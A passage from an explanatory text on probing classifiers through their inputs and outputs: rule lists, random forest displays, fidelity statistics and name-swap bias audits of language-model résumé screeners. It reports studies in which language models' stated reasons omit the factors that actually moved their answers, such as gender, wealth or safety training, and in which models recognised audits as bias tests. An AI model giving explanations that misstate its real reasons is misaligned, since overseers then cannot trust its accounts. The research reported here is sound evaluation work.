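4. Train a rule list on the simulated cases and these labels.
5. Hide the rules that decide few cases (low support) or whose label is uncertain (low confidence).
6. Draw the remaining rules, with one row per rule and one column per feature.

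The true outcomes are not used here, because the list should imitate the classifier, including its mistakes. Simulated cases help because a clinic may have only a few hundred real ones, and the list should also match the classifier on new patients.

For features with separate values, such as sex, the program counts how often each combination occurs in the data and generates only those combinations. It therefore cannot invent a pregnant man if both features are in this group and no record contains that error. For continuous features, it in effect picks a real case and adds random noise to each measurement. The standard deviation of the noise is

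σ × ( n(c + 2) / 4 )^(−1/(c + 4))

where σ is the feature's standard deviation, n the number of cases and c the number of continuous features. With 576 cases and eight features, all continuous, this is 0.55σ, or about 16 units for a glucose column with a standard deviation of 30. The program adds the noise to each feature separately, which weakens the links between them. A correlation of 0.9 in the real data drops to about 0.69 in the simulated cases. Some simulated patients will therefore be unrealistic, and the list may use up rules on describing how the model treats them.

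For step 4, Ming and colleagues used an existing algorithm called Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists. The program first cuts each continuous feature into ranges and collects combinations of conditions that occur often. The algorithm then chooses some of these combinations and puts them in order. Users can set a preferred list length and number of conditions per rule. This is the slow step, taking up to three minutes to learn a list of 40 rules from 7,000 cases and about half an hour to learn from 200,000 cases.

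### Reading the rows in order

Here is an invented list of three rules for a diabetes model, applied to 100 patients. The last row covers patients who match none of the rules.

| Rule | Glucose | Age | BMI | Label | Patients decided | Model gives the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 175 | | | High risk | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | | 30 or under | | Low risk | 40 | 39 |
| 3 | | | Above 30 | High risk | 20 | 12 |
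| Otherwise | | | | Low risk | 30 | 30 |

It is easy to read rule 3 as "patients with a BMI above 30 are at high risk". But a 25-year-old with a BMI of 35 and a glucose level of 120 gets the label "low risk", because rule 2 fits and comes first. Every row carries the unwritten condition "and no earlier rule applied". Written out in full, rule 3 is

IF glucose ≤ 175 AND age > 30 AND BMI > 30 THEN high risk

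The order of the rules can matter as much as their conditions. If rules 1 and 2 were swapped without any change in wording, a 25-year-old with a glucose level of 190 would go from high risk to low risk. An analyst therefore can't sort the rows by size or label, the way they could in a matrix of cases. Hiding a rule is also risky, because a hidden rule still decides its cases before they reach the rows below. RuleMatrix collapses hidden rules into a row that the user can expand.

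RuleMatrix shows the order of the rules with a vertical band to the left of the matrix. The band represents all the cases and narrows at each row, where the cases decided by that rule branch off. The columns can go in any order, and the program starts with the features that help decide the most cases. Each cell with a condition contains a small histogram of the feature, with the range that meets the condition shaded. At the end of each row, a coloured number gives the label and its probability.

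### How closely the list matches the model

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the list and the model give the same label:

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ [ F(x) = R(x) ]

Here F(x) is the model's label for case x, R(x) is the list's label, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over N cases. For the three-rule list, fidelity is (10 + 39 + 12 + 30) / 100 = 91 percent. Fidelity depends only on labels, not scores, so patients with scores of 0.51 and 0.95 count the same if both are above the threshold.

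Ming and colleagues extracted lists from neural networks with one, two and four hidden layers and from support vector machines (SVMs). The table shows the average fidelity over ten runs, in percent.

| Data set | Network, 1 layer | Network, 2 layers | Network, 4 layers | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Wine | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Iris | 96.3 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
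| Pima diabetes | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Abalone | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Bank marketing | 96.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 97.0 |
| Adult income | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |

Fidelity ranged from 86.8 to 97.9 percent. On the bank marketing data, it fell by seven points as the network grew from one hidden layer to four, probably because deeper networks can learn patterns that take more rules to describe. On several other data sets, depth made little difference.

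These percentages are misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. If a network labels 70 percent of patients healthy, a list with no rules that labels everyone healthy has a fidelity of 70 percent. An analyst should calculate this baseline before deciding whether 90 percent is good.

Ming and colleagues varied the number of simulated cases from a quarter of the training set to eight times its size. On all three data sets, simulating more cases generally raised fidelity but also made the list of rules longer. They suggest starting with as many simulated cases as real ones and adding more until the fidelity is good enough or the list passes a limit, such as 60 rules. The program can display more than 100 rules, but they had checked its readability only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 features. It may take hundreds of rules to match a complicated model acceptably.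 Rules are also of little use if the features mean nothing to a reader, as with the pixels of an image.

### The missing 9 percent

In their main example, Ming and colleagues trained a network on the Pima data to predict diabetes and extracted 22 rules. The list had a fidelity of 91 percent, and the network's accuracy on its training data was 79 percent. Rule 1 labels everyone with a glucose level above 176 as diabetic. Rules 2 to 5 label patients as healthy, each with a probability above 0.98. Because the matrix lines up the features, the researchers could see that these four rules mostly concerned patients under 32 with a BMI below 36.5.

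The two percentages measure different errors. The network gives the wrong label to 21 percent of the 576 training patients, or about 121 people. The list gives a different label from the network to 9 percent, or about 52 people, and each of these counts as an error in describing the network, even if the list's label is correct for the patient. Because there are only two labels, either the list or the network must be right whenever they disagree, so the list's accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 88 percent. A list that describes the network badly can therefore still predict diabetes more accurately than the network does.

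The overall figure also doesn't show where the disagreements are. In the three-rule example, eight of the nine disagreements come from rule 3, which has a fidelity of only 60 percent (12 out of 20). A doctor who uses rule 3 to explain why the model considers a patient high risk will be wrong about the model's label in two cases out of five. For patients decided by the other rows, the list almost always matches the model.

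RuleMatrix prints the fidelity of each rule next to its row, in green above 80 percent, yellow from 50 to 80 and red below 50. For a model with two labels, a rule at the bottom of the yellow range does no better than a coin toss, which would match the model half the time. A bar beside the number shows how many of the rule's cases the model got wrong, so users can tell a poor rule from a poor model. They also need to check the number of cases, because a small sample can make a rule look more faithful than it is. Rule 1 matched the model on ten patients out of ten, but a rule with a true fidelity of 75 percent would do that about 6 percent of the time.

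### Did the rules help to improve the network?

Ming and colleagues used the display to look for patients whose diabetes the network had missed. The rules suggested that young patients and those with very low or very high glucose were easy to classify, so the researchers filtered them out. This left 74 patients over 32 with glucose between 108 and 137, for whom the network's accuracy was 62 percent. The researchers then removed patients with a low BMI, who seldom have diabetes, and those with a very strong family history, who usually do. On the remaining 62 patients, accuracy was 56 percent.

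They added 31 training cases by sampling again from this difficult group, and retrained the network ten times. Average accuracy on the test data rose from 72.4 to 75.5 percent. The best retrained network reached 78.6 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for the best of the ten original networks, and they called this "significantly better".

The comparison of the best networks adds no evidence, because it selects the best of ten runs using the same test patients used to measure that run's success. The new runs had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the best of ten would typically be about 3.2 points above their average by chance alone. That gives 78.7 percent, almost exactly the reported result.

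The averages are better evidence, because a gain of 3.1 points is more than random differences between training runs would normally produce. But the test set had only 192 patients, so the gain amounts to about six more correct labels, and another random split of the data might have given a different result. Labelling every test patient healthy would have been right 69.8 percent of the time. The researchers did not try adding 31 randomly chosen patients, which would have shown whether choosing the difficult group mattered. They also did not report whether the new networks missed fewer people with diabetes, although that was the error they had set out to reduce.

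### Reading rules directly from the trees

An analyst who can inspect the trees in a random forest doesn't need to simulate cases, because the trees already contain rules. Popolin Neto (2022), in *Random Forest interpretability*, describes Explainable Matrix, a display that he and Fernando Paulovich published in 2020. This display and the two later forest displays below depend on the structure of the trees, so none of them is a pure input-output method. Someone who can only query the forest would have to train a surrogate first.

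Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf becomes one row. If a path requires glucose to be above 120, then at most 180, and later above 140, the row shows one range, 140 to 180. Someone reading a drawing of the tree would have to find and combine the three conditions themselves.

Unlike the rows of a rule list, these rows can be sorted freely, because exactly one rule in each tree fits a given case and no rule depends on an earlier one. The trees vote, so in a forest of 128 trees, 128 rules contribute to every prediction, and any of them may be outvoted. The full set of rules reproduces the forest exactly, so fidelity is a concern only when someone leaves rules out.

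Popolin Neto demonstrated the display on a forest of 128 trees that classified 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 features. The forest had 3,278 rules and was 99 percent accurate on test cases. He put the most important features on the left and, at the top, the rules with the highest coverage (the share of a class's training cases that a rule fits). When he hid the rules with low coverage and grouped the others by label, the display showed that low values of the most important features went with benign tumours and high values with malignant ones. The hidden rules still count towards the forest's predictions, so this pattern describes the forest's general tendency and may not explain a particular prediction.

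The full matrix can shrink each rule to a single line of pixels, but the height of the screen still limits how many rules fit. Displays for a single case avoid this problem because they need only one rule per tree. One such display lists the rules that apply to the case and keeps a running total of the votes. For the only test tumour the forest misclassified, the final vote was 55 percent for "benign".

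Another display shows what might change the label. For each tree, the program finds the rule with a different label that the case could satisfy with the smallest change. It measures the size of a change by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and adding the results. If glucose has a range of 200 and BMI a range of 40, raising glucose by 20 and BMI by 2 gives 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A change that satisfies a rule in one tree may not affect the other 127 votes, so the analyst has to run the forest on the altered case to see whether the label changes.

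### Choosing 80 rules out of 81,000

Larger forests have far too many rules for one screen. RuleExplorer, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in a paper of the same name, displays up to 80 at a time. It looks for the set of rules that minimises

Σ over cases (loss) − λ × Σ over chosen rules (anomaly score)

The loss for a case is zero if the chosen rules favour the forest's label by a clear margin, and it grows as that margin shrinks. Minimising the loss alone would select mainly common rules. The anomaly score adds unusual ones, which may point to faults. The program calculates this score by training a logistic regression to predict each rule's label from its conditions. If the regression gives the rule's actual label a probability of 0.1, the anomaly score is 0.9. A rule that approves credit for unemployed people on low incomes would score high. The weight λ is limited so that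 including unusual rules lowers fidelity by no more than 1 percent.

RuleExplorer assigns each rule that isn't displayed to the most similar one that is. When the user selects a row, the program chooses new representatives from the rules around it, so users can still reach every rule. The rows start in order of coverage, but users can sort them by confidence or anomaly score instead. They can also group rules that have the same label and similar conditions. The program groups the rows by the feature in the leftmost column first, then uses the next feature to arrange the rows within each group. Features that appear in many rules come first, and users can drag a column next to another to compare them.

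Li and colleagues tested the selection on 12 tree models with between 2,126 and 52,455 rules. With 80 rules each, RuleExplorer matched the models on 84 to 97 percent of test cases and RuleMatrix on 77 to 97 percent. On the three data sets with two classes, they differed by at most three points, so access to the trees improved fidelity only a little. It helped much more on a data set with seven levels of obesity, where the gap reached 11 points. The two displays are not equally easy to use even with the same number of rules, because a single rule decides each case in RuleMatrix, while the rules in RuleExplorer vote.

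The largest model examined, a stock price predictor, had 1,000 trees and 81,000 rules. Selecting the rules took three to four hours, compared with about a minute for a credit card model with 7,085 rules.

A bank account manager and a data scientist used RuleExplorer on the credit card model. The rule with the highest anomaly score approved young, single, unemployed applicants with modest incomes. It covered one person, an 18-year-old whose record listed ten years of work experience, and the manager changed that applicant's label to "rejected". Another suspicious rule approved people partly for having a driving licence. Most of the applicants it covered also had some income and no earlier defaults, which the manager thought were the real reasons for approval. After the pair corrected labels and added training cases, the model's accuracy rose from 83.6 to 88.6 percent.

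Part of that gain may be circular. About two thirds of the 500 test cases were artificial, and the manager had helped to label them. He also decided which training labels to correct and checked the added cases. A model retrained on his judgements would agree more often with test labels he had helped to set. The suspicious rules are still useful, because a bank can check them against its records without relying on the accuracy figure.

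### Grouping similar trees

Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, group whole trees instead of selecting rules. They first measure how far apart two rules with the same label are on each feature:

distance = 1 − overlap of the two ranges / length of the longer range

If one rule requires a glucose level from 140 to 200 and another requires 150 to 190, the ranges overlap by 40 units and the longer range spans 60, so the distance is 1 - 40/60, or 0.33. The program averages these distances over all the features. To compare two trees, it finds the closest match in the second tree for each rule in the first and averages those distances. Trees that apply the same tests in a different order count as identical, which is reasonable because they give the same labels.

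The program then groups the trees and picks the most central tree in each group as its representative. It matches every rule in each group to the closest rule of the representative and draws the matched rules on top of one another. In this display, rules are columns and features are rows. Dark areas show values that many of the matched rules accept, and wider columns show rules that classify more cases. Similar rules with the same label are next to each other.

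Sondag and colleagues tried this on a forest that identified six types of glass from nine features with 84 percent accuracy. In two of the groups of trees they compared, every tree split on barium first. In another, the first split was often on magnesium or sodium, and the rules were more complicated. A single summary tree would not have shown this difference. The display distinguishes features and classes by colour, so it works poorly when there are many of either. It also cannot yet trace one case through the forest.

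Their paper wrongly describes the rules in RuleMatrix as coming from decision trees. RuleMatrix learns them from simulated cases and the model's labels for those cases, so it also works for a neural network.

### Can people use these displays?

Ming and colleagues tested RuleMatrix on nine people aged 22 to 30, six of them graduate students in computer science. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, each participant did 12 tasks, two of each type, with a list of 20 rules for a diabetes network. The tasks included finding particular rules, identifying the rule that represented the network most reliably, and predicting the network's label for a given patient. For each type of task, 16 to 18 of the 18 answers were correct. Participants took just under 15 minutes on average.

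This shows that technically trained people can learn to read the matrix quickly. All but one of the 18 answers about which rule decides a patient's classification were correct, so the participants apparently coped with the order of the rules. But nobody did the same tasks with a plain text list, so the test cannot show that the matrix is better. The doctors and bank staff for whom Ming and colleagues designed the matrix did not take part. The mistakes in matching a rule to its written description all came from misreading the text, for instance confusing 29 < x with x < 29. Ming and colleagues took this as a sign that graphics show ranges more clearly than text.

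Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave people problems to solve with decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features. People who used tables were more accurate, faster and more confident, and participants voted tables the easiest to use. This supports putting rules in a grid, but it is weaker evidence for RuleMatrix in particular, because a decision table is usually arranged so that exactly one entry fits each case, and its readers don't have to keep earlier rules in mind. Ming and colleagues also mention research with conflicting results.

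*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that made the missing comparison with text, three years after RuleMatrix. Each of 338 participants recruited online saw one of four displays of the same 18 rules. One was an ordinary text list. The other three lined up the features in columns and showed the conditions as text, graphics or both. The rules came from diabetes data, but the researchers replaced the features with minerals such as calcium so that participants could not answer from what they knew about diabetes.

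For some questions, people had to find the most common label among the rules that fit a person with a given trait, such as high calcium. This took a little over 40 seconds per question with the text list. Lining up the features saved 18 to 19 seconds, whether the conditions were shown as text or graphics. For other questions, people had to find the most common value of a mineral among the rules that predicted a given label. Aligned text saved about 7 seconds on these, and aligned graphics about 11. Accuracy was high with every display and within three percentage points of accuracy with the text list.

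Columns therefore make rules faster to search, and most of the benefit comes from alignment, which a spreadsheet can also provide. The questions suited this layout because people could answer many of them by scanning a single column. The rules were unordered, and the questions did not test whether people understood the model behind them.

The forest displays have had smaller tests. Popolin Neto asked 13 people with a background in machine learning four multiple-choice questions about Explainable Matrix. Ten answered correctly about the overall pattern in the rules, and ten about the features behind a single prediction. The display of smallest changes was harder to read, with eight people correctly identifying changes that would support the existing label and six identifying changes that might reverse it. Guessing among the four options would have produced about three correct answers per question.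 Popolin Neto thinks the display of smallest changes is meant to answer too many questions at once and suits only experts on random forests.

Li and colleagues interviewed six experts, three of whom had already used RuleExplorer in the case studies. The experts liked the tool, particularly how it flagged unusual rules, but the researchers left a comparison with other displays for later. Sondag and colleagues watched two experts use their system. Both could find the most important features and the most frequent errors, but one was unsure how to judge whether the groups represented the whole forest. They rated its usability 70 and 82.5 out of 100, where the average for systems in general is 68. Sondag and colleagues add that researchers have tested forest displays on such different tasks and data sets that the results cannot be compared.

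## Varying the input when the classifier reads text

A spam filter or a résumé screener takes text as input instead of a row of values. Many text classifiers are now large language models, which are trained on text and respond to written requests. A company can use one to screen résumés by giving it each résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. An analyst can still change the input and see whether the label changes, but the methods for tables do not apply directly to text.

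In a table, the analyst can set the glucose column to 160 for every patient, but a text has no such columns. The word "manager" may occur three times in one résumé and never in another, and words have no natural order along which to draw a curve. Deleting words also causes extrapolation, because it often leaves sentences that nobody would write. For example, deleting "woman" from "a pregnant woman with a fever" leaves "a pregnant with a fever".

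Several parts of a text can also express the same idea. An applicant's gender may be evident from a first name, a title, a pronoun and membership of a women's chess club. Deleting one leaves the others, so the classifier's label may stay the same even if it depends on gender. Removing the name is not enough to hide the writer's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed identity, and other research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

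### What to change

| Unit | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Delete "friendly" from a review | A program can do it for any text and may find words nobody suspected | Unnatural sentences, and other words may carry the same idea |
| Phrase | Replace "led a team" with "worked in a team" | The sentence stays grammatical | Someone has to choose the phrases |
| Stated attribute | Change the name at the top of a résumé | Easy to repeat exactly in thousands of texts | The rest of the text may still point to the old value |
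| Concept | Rewrite everything that reveals the applicant's gender | Matches the way people give reasons | The rewriting may change other things too |

Changing single words works well in a first search for surprises, such as the "Dr." that turned up in positive reviews of doctors. To test a particular suspicion, it is better to change an attribute or a concept.

### Testing pairs of texts

1. Choose the attribute and write two versions of each text, by hand, from a template or with a language model.
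2. Check that nothing else changed. A program can list every difference between the versions, and a person should read a sample.
3. Query the classifier with each version several times, in separate requests with the same instructions.
4. Count the pairs whose labels differ, separately for each direction.

Suppose an analyst has two versions of each of 200 résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and runs each version through the screener once. The screener invites only the man in 26 pairs and only the woman in 10. The flip rate is (26 + 10) / 200 = 18 percent. The net effect is (26 − 10) / 200, or 8 percentage points in favour of men.

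If the name made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 7.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time and a value above 7.1 less than 1 percent of the time. Some researchers use a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 6.25 here. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten pairs made from the same résumé do not count as ten separate observations.

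### Labels that change by themselves

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can get different labels on different runs. Some of the flips in an 18 percent flip rate may therefore be due to chance rather than the name. To estimate how many, the analyst needs a control that classifies the same text again without changing it.

In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases through a medical system ten times each. Its decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons between identical runs. For six models, that rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 removed the differences in three of four models on local machines, but decisions from a model hosted by an outside provider still varied between runs. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), the graphics card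 and its software also affected which people's decisions flipped.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also showed what to expect from one query per version when there are two labels:

expected flip rate = flip rate for unchanged texts + average of (change in probability)²

The first term has to be averaged over both versions. In the résumé example, a man's name might raise every applicant's chance of an invitation by 8 points. That would add only 0.08² = 0.0064 to the flip rate, so unchanged texts would flip about 17.4 percent of the time. Alternatively, the name might decide the label in 16 pairs and have no influence on the other 184. Unchanged texts would then flip 10 percent of the time. The net effect is 8 points in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the control.

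A flip rate close to the control's therefore does not prove that the name has no effect. With one query per version, McNemar's test can still detect a consistent direction in the flips, but showing that a particular applicant's label depends on the name requires querying each version repeatedly.

### Labels that change with any rewording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1 percent. They recommend adding a second control, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about as much of the text as the edit being tested.

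More rewording causes more flips. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of the text changed by the paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 percent. A plot of these rates is the closest equivalent of a partial dependence curve for text, although its horizontal axis shows the amount of editing rather than the value of a feature.

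Yang and colleagues then rechecked a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect exceeded the variation between reruns, but in 12 of those 14 it did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. With only 100 patients, the recheck could have missed small effects. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the test too strict.

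Some effects remain after the paraphrase control. When a model classified 4,472 biographies as belonging to professors or nurses, changing a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The labels flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, so an analyst who saw only the labels could have dismissed the effect.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

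A language model can also explain its answers in words. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) checked such explanations against the models' behaviour and found that the explanations' accuracy depended on their type, the model and the task.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders but kept the ages and skills the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

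They turned this comparison into a general method:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the wealth of the people described.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to remove one concept, or to swap it between two people.
3. The model under study answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. A statistical model estimates the probability of each answer, using the results for similar concepts to steady the estimates.
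5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as a reason.

The effect of an edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answer probabilities move:

effect = Σ over answers p′ × ln(p′ / p)

Here p is an answer's probability before the edit, and p′ is its probability after. For the nurse question, the effect of swapping the genders is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42. If a concept has several edits, the method averages their effects. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it.

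Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from a test for social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows the average scores with 90 percent intervals.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

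The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but the individual questions are more informative. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and said the question was ambiguous. When the men's wealth was removed, it often chose the one who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. GPT-4o never gave wealth as a reason, though wealth had an effect of 0.64, and always cited the men's actions, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgements.

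In a medical question about a patient with anorexia, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never mentioned that she was alert and oriented, which had an effect of 0.32. Explanations fared better on the five social questions with a clear answer in the text, where all three models scored 0.95.

A model with a high score can also make the more harmful kind of omission. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed the influence of safety training.

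The edits are the weakest part of the method. Matton and colleagues checked 50 from each set and found errors in 6 percent of the social ones and 10 percent of the medical ones, usually because GPT-4o had changed a concept in only some places or changed another concept as well. Even a correct edit can fail to remove an idea. After GPT-4o deleted the word "anorexic", the text still described a patient who refused meals and called herself fat, so a model could infer the diagnosis. The measured effect was only 0.04, which may make explanations that rightly cite anorexia look unfaithful. Asking 50 times accounts for random variation, but part of an effect could still be a reaction to the rewording, which a paraphrase control would have shown. The models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

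### Auditing résumé screeners by swapping names

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They gave each model one candidate at a time, at temperature 0, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

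The table shows five of the models. A positive net effect favours White names.

| Model | Only the White name invited | Only the Black name invited | Flip rate | Net effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
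| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 |

GPT-oss-120b flipped twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5, but almost equally in both directions. Ranking models by flip rate would therefore have made GPT-oss-120b look more biased than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

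Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias has reversed since 2023, but only one of their models dates from that year. They accounted for each advertisement appearing in four pairs, but not for names being reused from fixed lists, so a few unusual names could explain part of a gap. Names can also suggest social class.

The results may also depend on how the audit presents the applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five newer models, which rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at once. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When all four applicants had the same profile and differed only in name, the models always ranked them as equal. They also ranked applicants as equal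 when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about how the models treat race. When asked what such a request was for, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues' models were given one candidate at a time, which makes the comparison harder to detect.

Editing the text differently can reverse the result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six ethnic groups and asked five older models to suggest a salary. In both recruiter roles tested, every model suggested higher salaries on average for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. The models included GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' audit.

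The two audits differed in the outputs they asked for and in what they changed. Keita and colleagues' male versions used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used words such as "empathetic". A program confirmed that the versions differed only in the intended places, but this check could not separate the effect of the name from that of the adjectives. They therefore tried every combination of the two on 300 résumés. In the ordinary recruiter role, the male name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's salaries, while the male-coded words raised them by 1.03 percent. For DeepSeek, the name, title and pronouns accounted for 59 percent of the gap.

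### Rules for text classifiers

Rule extraction has carried over to language models more readily than partial dependence has. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from small language models they had trained for single tasks, such as detecting spam or toxic comments. Rules based on whether certain words occur in the text, which is the obvious approach, had an average fidelity of 74.6 percent on five two-label tasks when they used 32 words.

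J-Miner instead translates the model's internal activity into words. A rule can then test whether "worse" appears in the translation, even if the text never contains that word. With only 16 of these conditions, fidelity on the same tasks was 91.6 percent. The gap suggests how much a classifier uses ideas that no short list of words can capture.

J-Miner needs access to the model's internals, so it is not a pure input-output method. After it has produced the rules, a small separate program can learn to predict their conditions from the text alone. On six tasks, this program reached a fidelity of 91 to 93 percent. The rules are less reliable on the classifier's mistakes. In 281 test cases where the classifier was wrong, J-Miner's rules gave the same wrong label 66 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent, or about chance, for the rules based on literal words.

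## Judging what the results show about the model's reasoning

Curves, removal explanations and extracted rules all describe how a classifier's outputs change with its inputs, but people often read them as descriptions of how it reasons. Krause and colleagues wrote in 2016 that looking at inputs and outputs can help people "understand the reasoning behind outcomes". A year later, they admitted that their earlier groupings had mostly reflected the structure of the data, yet they described a removal explanation as the "logic (or rule)" a classifier uses to assign a label. Their queries showed only that deleting certain drugs from a patient's record changed the label.

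The table lists five claims an analyst might want to make about a diabetes model, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This patient's score changed when the glucose value changed | Two queries, or many if the model's outputs vary at random |
| The score rises with glucose on average over these patients | A partial dependence curve, a description of the background data and a check for extrapolation |
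| The model does not use postcode | A test of every possible input, or a look inside the model |
| The model works by a particular internal procedure | Access to the model's internals |
| High glucose causes diabetes | Causal knowledge from outside the model, or an experiment on patients |

The last claim is about patients, so even a complete account of the model's internals would not establish it. Someone who had read every weight in the pneumonia network could know how an asthma entry lowers the score without knowing that hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care.

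### A flat curve does not prove disuse

Here, a model "uses" a feature if changing that feature alone changes the score for at least one possible input. One pair of queries can therefore prove that a model uses postcode. To prove from queries alone that it doesn't, an analyst would have to try every possible input.

A flat partial dependence curve is much weaker evidence. The effects may cancel, as they did for the feature that raised the score for half the cases and lowered it for the rest. Individual curves would reveal this, but they can all be flat even when the model uses the feature. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score of transplant patients who take a steroid and otherwise ignores the steroid. If nobody in the background data has had a transplant, every individual curve for the steroid is flat.

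Retraining without the feature also does not show whether the original model used it. If the new model predicts equally well, the feature was dispensable, but the original model may still have used it, like the model that returned x₁ when x₂ would have worked equally well.

A surrogate's use of a feature also does not show that the model uses it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through those two features. If their effects are curved, a linear model cannot fit them exactly and may use race to make up the difference. If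 COMPAS has a race entry, an analyst with access to the tool could have looked for a direct effect by changing only that entry. Finding none would still not show that the tool is fair, because criminal history is correlated with race.

### How little of the input space queries can cover

The hospital model predicted admission from 398 yes-or-no medication entries, so it accepts 2³⁹⁸, or about 6 × 10¹¹⁹, different inputs. A computer making a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

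Suppose the model responds strangely at one particular setting of 20 of these features, whatever the other 378 are. About 6 × 10¹¹³ inputs trigger the response, but a random query has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being one of them. A million random queries would miss the response 39 percent of the time. An analyst would need about 3.1 million queries for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

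Random queries also describe very odd patients, each taking about 199 drugs. Real records are more relevant to a hospital, and an analyst can use them to estimate a limit on how often changing a feature affects the score. If the analyst changes one feature in n randomly chosen records and no score changes, then with 95 percent confidence the change would affect fewer than about 3/n of all such records. For the 4,784 test patients in the hospital study, that limit is about 0.06 percent, or one patient in 1,600. It applies only to the changes the analyst tried, on patients like those in the sample, and not to unusual inputs that someone chooses on purpose.

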